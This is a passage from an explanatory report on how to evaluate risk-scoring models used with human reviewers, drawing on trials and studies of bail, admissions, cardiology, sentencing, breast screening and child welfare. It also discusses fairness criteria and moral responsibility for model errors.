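In all these results, whether a decision is correct depends on what the defendant would do on a signature bond. Some defendants would commit a new crime with or without cash bail, so setting it for them counts as correct even though it doesn't prevent the crime. Researchers need stronger assumptions to distinguish these defendants from those whom bail would stop. The choice between cash bail and a signature bond also doesn't determine who goes free, because some defendants pay cash bail and others given a signature bond stay in jail on another authority's order.

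### A score that could have been different

Judges in Dane County saw either one tool's output or none. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* instead tested whether it matters which model produces the score. Models with similar overall accuracy often give the same person different scores, which is known as predictive multiplicity. If reviewers follow the score, the decision about an applicant could depend on an arbitrary choice, such as how many years of data the developers used.

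The experiment took place at a selective US university that had stopped requiring admissions tests. Researchers trained two models to predict admission from past decisions, one on one year of applications and the other on two. Their AUCs on a later set of applications were 0.81 and 0.82. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants, from a model chosen at random. Since neither model was clearly better, no applicant received a score that the researchers knew to be worse.

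The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%). The university admitted about 4.4% of them when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. An effect of one point would raise an applicant's chance of admission from 4% to 5%, an increase of a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out officers simply obeying the score, but it doesn't rule out a smaller influence that would still matter to applicants.

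The lack of a clear effect has two possible explanations. Officers may have given the score real weight but sensibly treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Or they may have hardly used it, in which case the arbitrary differences did no harm but the model was of little use. The experiment does not show which explanation is right because every officer saw a score for every applicant.

Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, which the researchers take as evidence that the scores influenced decisions. But the same pattern would appear if no officer had looked at a score, because the models predicted admission from the university's past decisions. A third group of applications with no score would have helped to show whether officers used the scores at all.

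### A device that doctors seldom used

A British trial shows more clearly where the effect may have been lost. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 205 primary care practices to receive AI stethoscopes or continue usual care. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals, and its algorithms indicate whether each of three heart conditions is present. Randomising whole practices made sense because the trial tested training and routine use as well as the device.

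After 12 months, practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). This intention-to-treat result compares the practices as the researchers assigned them, regardless of how much the doctors used the device. The upper end of the interval is only a 2% increase in the rate of diagnosis, so any benefit was probably small.

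Doctors recorded 12,725 examinations with the device, while the practices had 701,933 registered patients. The device therefore reached fewer than 2% of patients, even if every examination was of a different person. At the practices' average rate, about 24 of those examined would have been diagnosed with heart failure in a year. Doubling that number would have added less than 2% to the 1,342 cases the practices diagnosed. So even if the device doubled detection among the patients examined, the trial could not have shown a clear overall benefit unless doctors used it mainly on patients at much higher risk.

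In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an Imperial College London article on the trial, Medcalf reports that patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as patients not examined with it. Medcalf treats this as a sign that the device performed well, but doctors chose whom to examine, and they listen to the hearts of people they are already worried about. Statistical adjustment can correct only for the differences between the two groups that appear in their records.

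The device may work, but the randomized comparison shows only that supplying it in this way did not increase diagnoses. That finding is more relevant to a health service deciding whether to buy stethoscopes. Medcalf reports that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to the examination and connected poorly with the record system. The service could try to fix those problems before running another trial.

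### From availability to treatment

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, divide the route from a model to a patient's health into steps, and an effect can disappear at any of them. A hospital makes the model available. A clinician may consider its recommendation, then decides whether to treat. The patient may not receive the intended treatment, and only the treatment received affects the outcome. With the stethoscopes, the trouble came at the second step, where the clinician considers the recommendation. In Dane County, judges did change their decisions in response to the tool, but the changes brought no clear improvement.

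Routine records usually show only the treatment and the outcome. An analyst can often rerun the model on old records to find out what it recommended, but a match with the treatment does not prove that the clinician followed the recommendation. Suppose the treatment is a yes-or-no choice, clinicians intend what the model recommends in 80% of cases, and patients independently receive the intended treatment in 90%. The treatment will then match the recommendation in 74% of cases. This includes 2% in which the clinician decided against the recommendation but the patient received the recommended treatment anyway. The clinicians might also have chosen many of the same treatments without the model.

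The overall rate at which clinicians follow the model is not enough to predict its effect either. Yang and colleagues imagine two equally large groups of patients, and the model recommends treatment for all of them. Treatment cuts the rate of bad outcomes by 20 percentage points in the first group and does nothing in the second. If clinicians follow the model for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, the overall rate of following it is 70%. It is also 70% if the two figures are reversed, but then the rate of bad outcomes across all patients is 4 percentage points higher.

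An evaluation has to specify which kind of model-assisted care it is comparing to care without a model. Yang and colleagues define four versions of model-assisted care, depending on whether clinicians may depart from the model's recommendation and whether patients always receive the intended treatment. A study that assumes perfect compliance at both steps can greatly overestimate how useful a model will be in a real clinic.

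The framework shows what an institution should record, although it does not estimate any effect. The benefits office should log whether the caseworker considered the flag before deciding, what they intended to do and why, and whether the suspension took effect. A record that the flag appeared on the screen is not enough, because the caseworker may not have read it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Many institutions introduce a model without running a trial, so an evaluator has to look for a comparison that the launch happened to create. Virginia's courts introduced a risk score for certain nonviolent offenders across most of the state in July 2002. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25% of these offenders out of jail and prison. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the sentencing form recommended an alternative punishment, but judges could ignore it.

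*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. This method, called regression discontinuity, relies on the two groups being almost identical except for the recommendation. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the defendants who received it.

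This comparison does not show whether adopting the score did any good, because the court might have treated both groups differently without it. To estimate the score's effect, Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences, which here meant comparing the change in outcomes for offenders whom the score covered with the change for those whom it did not. The method assumes that outcomes in both groups would have followed the same trend without the score.

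The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the published study gives estimates from 64,594 cases. After adjustment, the share of covered offenders who went to jail or prison rose by 1.0 percentage point relative to the others (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 2.7). The share convicted of another felony within three years rose by 0.8 points (−0.2 to 1.8). The score moved punishment from low-risk to high-risk defendants without reducing imprisonment or reoffending.

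This is partly because judges were not trying only to prevent crime. Young defendants had high scores because age predicts reoffending, but judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed it. An evaluator who counted only reoffending would mistake this leniency for poor prediction by the judges. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

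The score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579. A more complex model with more data reached 0.591, partly because the tool covered similar offenders. Even judges who always followed such a score would have had limited ability to reduce crime.

Virginia's rules allowed its separate score for sex offenders only to lengthen the recommended range of sentences, but average sentences fell after the score was introduced. Testing the model on its own would not have revealed this drop. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame for being lenient.

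### Breast screening, where support helped

The MASAI trial in Sweden shows that decision support can improve results in routine work. It randomly assigned women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and determined whether one or two of them read each scan.

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that earlier results from the trial showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work, without an increase in false positives. The final results concern interval cancers, which screening failed to catch in time and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88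 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it, and it narrowly did. It did not show that the rate was lower, although AusDoc reported that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%. Large interval cancers were less common with AI (38 compared with 48), but this comparison was only descriptive.

The stronger evidence of benefit is that sensitivity rose by nearly 7 percentage points with no loss of specificity. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding extra cancers at screening. Some of these would probably have been found at a later round, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose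 for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they started, which is reassuring, but the trial has not shown a reduction in deaths.

Selective labels were less of a problem in the screening trial than in the bail trial. Women whom radiologists do not recall can still develop symptoms, so missed cancers are found in both groups, and further tests show which recalls were false alarms. The trial could therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each group, not just the difference between them.

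The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the marks on the scans and how much from giving the riskiest scans two readers. The arrangement may have helped because the AI was part of the radiologists' normal reading process, whereas the doctors with stethoscopes had to remember to pick up a separate device.

### Choosing a design

The best design depends on what the institution can vary.

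| Situation | Comparison | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff can work with the output in some cases and without it in others** | Randomly chosen cases with and without it | How seeing the output changes errors | Staff may apply what they learn from it to the other cases |
| **The model changes how a whole office works** | Randomly chosen offices with and without it | The effect of introducing it, including any failure to use it | It takes many offices |
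| **Every case must have a score** | Randomly chosen scores from two equally good models | Whether the particular score sways decisions | It cannot show whether having a score helps |
| **The model is in use with a fixed cut-off** | Cases just above and just below the cut-off | Whether the recommendation influences decisions | It covers only cases near the cut-off |
| **The model was launched for some kinds of case only** | Changes in covered and uncovered cases | The effect of adopting it | Something else may have changed at the same time |

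An institution that has not yet launched its model should randomise if it can. If it plans to introduce the model office by office, it can choose the order at random at little extra cost. If the model is already in use, the last two comparisons are most useful together. In Virginia, for example, one showed that judges responded to the score, and the other showed that reoffending did not fall.

The benefits office could randomise claims, because it can send each one to either of two queues. It should compare all the claims in the two queues, including those whose flags nobody read, and use its logs to find out where any benefit of the flags was lost. It should also pay for a full investigation of a random sample of suspended claims to estimate the total number of wrongful suspensions, which the trial alone cannot provide.

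One batch would not be enough. With 1,000 claims in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the estimated saving of 46 units would run from a saving of about 97 to an increase of about 5, so the office could not rule out that the model made no difference. It would need about 2,500 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 46 units.

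## Error rates across groups after human review

The benefits office's estimated saving of 46 units is a total over all claimants. Wrongful suspensions could fall for most of them and rise for a minority without the total showing it. The evaluator therefore has to compare error rates between groups, both in the model's flags and in the caseworkers' decisions.

### Why a calibrated score gives unequal error rates

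Between-group calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same observed frequency in every group. For example, 60% of the claims scored 60% contain an error in every group. Equal error rates mean that the model flags the same share of sound claims in each group and misses the same share of erroneous ones. A model can rarely meet both requirements when the groups have different base rates.

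Suppose a model scores each claim's chance of containing a serious error as either 60% or 10%, and flags the claims scored 60%. Both scores are accurate in both groups. The office runs the model on 1,000 claims from each group, and 40% of the claims from group A contain a serious error, compared with 20% from group B. For the scores to match these rates, the model must give a score of 60% to 600 claims in A and 200 in B.

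| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, serious error** | 360 | 120 |
| **Flagged, sound** | 240 | 80 |
| **Not flagged, serious error** | 40 | 80 |
| **Not flagged, sound** | 360 | 720 |
| **False positive rate** | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| **False negative rate** | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A flagged claim is equally likely to contain an error in both groups. However, the model flags sound claims four times as often in group A as in group B, and it misses errors four times as often in B.

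The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If *p* is a group's base rate, *v* the share of its flags that are correct and *m* its false negative rate, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the flags are never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova independently published versions of this result in 2016. It helps explain the dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts. Journalists at ProPublica reported unequal error rates for Black and white defendants, and other researchers replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. Both findings can be true, and the choice of which criterion fairness requires can't be settled by arithmetic.

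The office could equalise the false positive rates by flagging only a quarter of group A's claims scored 60%, chosen at random. Both rates would then be 10%, but the model would miss 310 of A's 400 errors. A caseworker who opens the file may be able to distinguish A's false flags from its correct ones, which is impossible from the score alone.

### How reviewers change the gap

Suppose caseworkers review the flagged claims, never reject a correct flag, and reject some share of the false flags, called the catch rate. The false positive rate of their decisions is then the model's false positive rate multiplied by one minus the catch rate.

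| False flags rejected | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| **None in either group** | 40% | 10% |
| **Half in each group** | 20% | 5% |
| **Three quarters in A, none in B** | 10% | 10% |
| **A quarter in A, three quarters in B** | 30% | 2.5% |

The model is the same in every row, so auditing it alone cannot show how unequal the decisions will be. Even-handed review halves both rates, but sound claims in A are still four times as likely to end in suspension as those in the other group. In the last row they are twelve times as likely, although the gap has shrunk slightly, from 30 to 27.5 percentage points. An auditor should therefore publish both groups' rates, not just one measure of the gap.

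Equal false positive rates do not remove every disparity either. In the third row, 86% of suspensions in A are correct, compared with 60% in B. The office still misses 10% of the errors in A and 40% in B, because nobody reviews the unflagged claims.

### Kentucky judges and a uniform recommendation

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used 142,089 cases to estimate how Kentucky's 2011 bail law affected Black and white defendants. The law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges already had risk scores before the law, so the main change was the recommendation. Albright compared the change in the use of lenient bail for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation.

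Before the law, judges granted lenient bail to 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. In a combined analysis, the difference between these increases was 8.0 points, with a standard error of 3.5.

If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because a larger share of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so judges' departures from the recommendation added 6 points.

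Most of the unequal effect came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a 10-percentage-point higher share of Black defendants responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. A judge who ignored the recommendation for everyone would look even-handed in an audit of their own courtroom, but would still widen the gap across the state if many of their defendants were Black.

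The study measures leniency, so it does not show whether judges made more mistakes about Black defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk score, which some had not done before, so part of the estimated effect may come from the score itself. In a revised version, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. The revised estimate is that the recommendation increased lenient bail near the cut-off by 30–40%, down from 50%. The revision's abstract and introduction no longer report the racial result. The evidence for that result is therefore weaker than the evidence that recommendations influence judges.

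### Child welfare workers in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff made decisions that were less racially unequal than the scores of the tool advising them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives a score from 1 to 20 when someone reports a concern about a child, and staff decide whether to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more.

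| Share of all reported children in the group | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool alone would investigate** | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
| **Tool would investigate, workers did not** | 22.3% | 17.6% | |
| **Tool would not investigate, workers did** | 13.1% | 19.5% | |
| **Workers investigated** | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The article's text gives 29.5% for white children in the third row, but its own counts imply 19.5%.

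The gap narrowed because workers disagreed with the tool so often, and these figures do not show that they favoured Black children when they did. Workers rejected 31% of the tool's recommendations to investigate Black children and 35% of those for white children. When the tool did not recommend an investigation, they investigated 45% of Black children and 40% of white children. If they had overridden each kind of recommendation equally often for both groups, the gap would have fallen to about 5 points instead of 9. The remaining 9-point gap is not proof of bias, because Black children were also more likely to have the very highest scores. Nor is the narrower gap proof of good judgement, because deciding every report by coin toss would have removed the gap altogether.

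Interviews with 13 staff are some evidence that they used judgement. Several said the tool scored families too high if they had long records of contact with public services, and that they adjusted for this. Some also considered racial bias in who gets reported. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used corrected data from the county and found a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the workers. The main result held, but the tool, which had appeared 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, now appeared 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which was better. Both analyses used recalculated scores, but until late 2017 workers had sometimes seen the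 miscalculated scores that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined. Some apparent overrides may therefore have been decisions that agreed with the score the worker saw.

The county never let the tool decide alone, and Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical". They compared 79,725 reports, mainly of neglect, from before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by an estimated 3.3 percentage points. The reduction was largest among reports with the highest scores, which staff now had to investigate unless a supervisor approved an exception.

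Cheng and Stapleton measured how workers changed the gap that the tool would have produced alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues measured how the tool changed the gap in the workers' decisions. People and tool together might produce a smaller gap than either alone, but the evidence that the tool helped is mixed. Stapleton and colleagues used corrected data in which the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after. They counted children and did not adjust for other trends, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports over a longer period. Two of the three researchers on the Rittenhouse study also helped develop the tool.

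A smaller gap between groups in investigation rates doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in errors. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted an investigation as a false positive if no child entered foster care within six months, and a decision not to investigate as a false negative if a child entered foster care in that time. The published figures appear to be shares of all reports rather than the usual false positive and false negative rates.

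| Share of all reports | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **False positives, Black children** | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| **False positives, white children** | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| **False negatives, Black children** | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| **False negatives, white children** | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Both kinds of error became less common in both groups, but the gaps between the groups barely changed. Foster care placement is also a crude measure of whether an investigation was needed, because an investigation can help a family whose children stay at home.

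Randomised evidence is more limited. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black, so the result may not carry over to a county like Allegheny, where half of the reports involve a Black child.

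### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers can also widen a gap by accepting a model's output more readily when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the benefits office, it would mean a lower catch rate for the stereotyped group. If that group were A, the result could resemble the 30% and 2.5% in the earlier example.

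Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. In the second, participants received advice predicting a teacher's performance, and the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This bias was similar whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

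The third experiment, with civil servants, found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary awareness, and the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways. An office should therefore measure its own caseworkers' catch rates in each group rather than assume the bias is present or absent.

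### When leaving out group membership backfires

An office worried about unequal treatment might leave group membership out of its model. If the model made the decisions alone, two claims that differed only in the claimant's group would then get the same result. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that leaving out group membership can increase disparity when a person makes the decision.

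Suppose a model predicts how much the office has overpaid on otherwise similar claims. The true averages are £110 in group A and £100 in group B, and the groups are the same size. A caseworker believes the averages are £135 and £75. Without group information, the model predicts £105 for everyone. This matches the caseworker's overall average and doesn't indicate how the groups differ, so the caseworker still believes they differ by £60.

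A model with group information predicts £110 for A and £100 for B. If the caseworker averages each prediction with their earlier belief, the new estimates are £122.50 for A and £87.50 for B, a difference of £35.

| Difference between the groups' estimates | Group left out | Group included |
|---|---|---|
| **Full automation** | £0 | £10 |
| **Caseworker reads the prediction** | £60 | £35 |

Including the group increases disparity under full automation and reduces it in decision support. In the simplest version of the model, the expected difference after the caseworker sees the group's own prediction is

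(*σ*²*δ* + *kτ*²*Δ*) / (*σ*² + *kτ*²).

Here *δ* is the difference the caseworker believed in, *Δ* is the true difference, and *k* is the number of past cases from each group. The term *σ*² measures how much individual cases vary, and *τ*² measures how unsure the caseworker was. With more past cases, the estimate moves towards the true £10. If the caseworker were completely certain, *τ* would be zero and the estimate would never change.

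Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for large samples, in which including group membership in the model also makes the assisted decisions more accurate. The proof assumes accurate training data and a reader who reasons well from a mistaken belief. If past caseworkers had recorded too many errors in A, a model with group information would reproduce their mistake and could reinforce the reader's mistaken belief. Better information would also do little to change the decisions of a reader who simply wanted to treat A more harshly. The law may forbid any use of the characteristic.

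In a laboratory experiment, 1,241 participants made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. For some participants, this average combined men and women, while for others it included only people of the test-taker's gender. Participants earned more for accurate guesses.

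Women had scored higher than men on average. But after the researchers weighted the profiles to match the original test-takers, guesses were lower for women than for men among participants who saw averages for both genders combined. Among participants who saw separate averages for men and women, the difference in guesses was indistinguishable from zero. Gender information therefore reduced the disparity, as the model predicted.

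However, the explanation seems to differ from the one in the model. Among men and women of similar age and education, participants given averages for men and women combined rated the two groups about equally. Gender information raised the ratings of women, which widened the difference between the groups but brought it closer to the true one. Participants had apparently misunderstood how education related to scores among men and women, rather than marking women down directly. Gillis and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results support testing a model with the people who will use it before removing group information, but they do not confirm the mechanism in the proof.

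### Auditing three stages

To find where a disparity arises, an auditor should follow the same cases through three stages and report each group separately.

| Stage | What to measure in each group |
|---|---|
| **Score** | Calibration, and the model's false positive and false negative rates |
| **Override** | The catch rate, and the share of correct flags that reviewers dismiss |
| **Final decision** | The false positive and false negative rates of the decisions |

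The auditor needs both measures at the override stage because reviewers can also miss errors more often in one group than in another. If caseworkers in the two-group example dismissed a tenth of correct flags in each group, the false negative rate would rise from 10% to 19% in A and from 40% to 46% in B. If reviewers also see unflagged cases, the auditor should count how often they act on them, as the Allegheny comparison did.

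The auditor needs an independent investigation of a random sample of claims, including suspended and unflagged ones. If the auditor relied on the caseworkers' decisions instead, and the caseworkers had wrongly confirmed most flags in group A, the model would look especially accurate for that group.

The Kentucky result is a reason to compare groups within each caseworker's files as well as across the office. Assigning files to caseworkers at random would prevent one group from getting stricter caseworkers. To learn whether the flags cause a disparity, the office could hide them in randomly chosen cases, as the Dane County bail trial did with risk scores.

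The audit also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates *c*₁ and *c*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

7.85 × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

false flags from each group. In the two-group example, false flags make up 24% of claims in A and 8% in B, which gives the following sample sizes.

| Catch rates to tell apart | False flags per group | Claims from A | Claims from B |
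|---|---|---|---|
| **50% and 70%** | 91 | 380 | 1,140 |
| **50% and 60%** | 385 | 1,600 | 4,810 |
| **50% and 55%** | 1,562 | 6,510 | 19,530 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times the sample. The sample must also be larger when one group is a small minority. The original benefits model produces 90 false flags per 1,000 claims. If a fifth of those came from a minority group, the office would need about 13,500 claims to distinguish a 50% catch rate in that group from a 60% rate among everyone else. The office could reduce the work by investigating a larger share of the minority group's flags.

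These calculations treat every decision as independent, but decisions by the same caseworker tend to be alike. The Kentucky study's standard error allowed for this similarity among each judge's decisions. It was 3.5 points despite the study's 142,089 cases, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a racial difference only if the difference is about 10 points or more. An office that checked 100 false flags per group would often miss a difference in catch rates of less than 20 points, even if every decision were independent. It should therefore publish the confidence interval, because a difference that is not statistically significant could still be large.

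## Whether human review changes the moral weight of a model's errors

An audit can show that the benefits model wrongly flags 90 sound claims and that careful caseworkers clear 60 of them. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much the 60 corrected mistakes should count against the model and who should be responsible for the other 30, and the audit cannot settle either question. The answers affect how good a model must be before an office may use it to advise people.

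### A score as mere evidence

A vendor might argue that the model's errors have no moral weight because a wrong score harms nobody until someone acts on it. In decision support, a person chooses whether to act, and whoever makes a choice is responsible for its effects. On this argument, only the caseworkers' error rates matter morally.

The moral weight of a model's errors depends partly on what people do with its predictions. Hedden (2021) notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that people can use a fair predictive algorithm unfairly, and that some predictions lead to no decision at all. If caseworkers caught every false flag without harming or burdening the claimant, it would be hard to say whom the flags had wronged.

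But caseworkers do not catch every false flag, and they never see the errors that the model misses.

| | False flags that end in suspension | Misses that stay missed | Share of the model's 110 errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full automation** | 90 of 90 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| **Careful review** | 30 of 90 | 20 of 20 | 45% |
| **Cursory review** | 81 of 90 | 20 of 20 | 92% |

The model's 20 misses have the same effect as they would under full automation. In the benefits office, they cost public money. In a clinic where doctors read only the scans that a model flags, misses would leave patients with untreated disease.

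A false flag can also do harm before anyone decides, because the claimant may have to find documents and wait for the money. If this does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful suspension, a false flag causes an average of 0.43 units of harm under careful review and 1 unit under either cursory review or full automation. On average, cursory review is no better for honest claimants than full automation.

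Some philosophers hold that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. One of Hedden's examples is assuming from base rates that a Black man is a member of staff rather than a guest. If these philosophers are right, a mistaken flag may wrong a claimant merely by making an official suspect them, although a suspicion based on the facts of a claim is less troubling than one based on race.

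More than one party can be responsible for the consequences of a decision. A doctor chooses a patient's treatment, but a laboratory that knowingly sends out unreliable test results shares responsibility for what follows. Likewise, a caseworker's responsibility for a suspension does not remove the vendor's. Review makes false flags less serious to the extent that reviewers catch them, but it does not affect mistakes they never see.

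### Different standards for predictions and decisions

A better argument is that human review leaves some moral weight on the model, but for its calibration rather than its error rates. Its premises are that predictions and decisions have to meet different standards, and that in decision support the model only predicts. If calibration is the standard for predictions, a calibrated model meets it, and error rates test the reviewer's decisions.

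*On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) divides an algorithmic decision system into a predictive model, which estimates a probability, and a decision function, which turns that probability into an action. In one example, the model estimates a 14.8% chance of default for a loan applicant with an income of $35,000 and no late payments. The decision function grants the loan because it approves any applicant whose estimated chance of default is below 30%.

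Two hiring examples show that a biased belief and an unfair outcome can occur separately. In one, an employer believes that women are incapable of hard work but still hires a woman because she is far better qualified than the man competing with her. The job goes to the right person despite the employer's bias. In the other, an employer correctly believes that people with a parent at the firm are more productive, and prefers to hire them. Few non-Christian applicants have such a parent, so they lose opportunities even when they are equally talented and hard-working. The belief is accurate, but the distribution of jobs is unfair if people with equal talent and diligence should have equal chances.

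In decision support, the human reviewer makes at least part of the decision. This alone does not show that the model should be judged by its calibration. Beigang deliberately leaves open which test of bias is right for predictions, and mentions both calibration and equal error rates as candidates.

The benefits model's flags also reflect a judgment about how bad a missed error is compared with a false flag, because someone at the office chose the threshold for flagging a file. The model's error rates partly depend on that choice, so the office has to answer for them. The argument that the model only predicts and the reviewer decides is stronger where the reviewer sees a probability for every file and applies their own threshold.

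### Calibration and equal error rates

When base rates differ between groups, a calibrated model usually has unequal error rates. Hedden uses an example about coins to argue that this is not a defect. Each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
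|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| **People whose coin lands heads** | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 40% |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible use of the labels, so it does not treat anyone unfairly for being in room B. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical fairness criteria that Hedden considers, including equal error rates, even though the two rooms have the same base rate. Room B has more errors because its coins are closer to fifty-fifty. The algorithm cannot violate the remaining criterion, calibration within each group.

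The example rules out the other criteria but does not prove that calibration is necessary for fairness. Hedden thinks it is necessary because a given score would otherwise be stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another. Hedden also thinks calibration is probably not sufficient.

Critics object that rooms are unlike races or sexes. Hedden replies that a single counterexample shows that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is correct, but unequal error rates might still be unfair between groups with a history of injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The article also reports Hu's objection that a score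 calibrated for some groups, such as men and women, will not be calibrated for every possible group unless it is perfectly accurate. The claim that a score "means the same thing" for everyone is therefore too strong.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues more directly against equal false positive rates. In the paper's example, a teacher grades two sections of a course. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. The wrong Bs therefore go to 2 of the 20 A papers (10%) in the first section and 4 of the 10 (40%) in the second.

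Filbert, an A student in the second section, got a B and complains that the grading was unfair to that section. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to prefer the other section, where a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that if the higher rate gives nobody in the second section a reason to prefer the first, nobody has a complaint of unfairness based on it.

Long's argument works for Filbert because the teacher would have read the same paper in either section. Membership in a social group, however, can affect what evidence exists about a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness", in which poor people who would repay a loan struggle to show that they differ from those who would not. A caseworker can reduce this problem by phoning a claimant and asking for new evidence, but not by rereading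 what the model has already used. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) also identifies conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to nobody envying another person's treatment. Long's claim that unequal rates give no one a reason to prefer another group may therefore fail in some settings.

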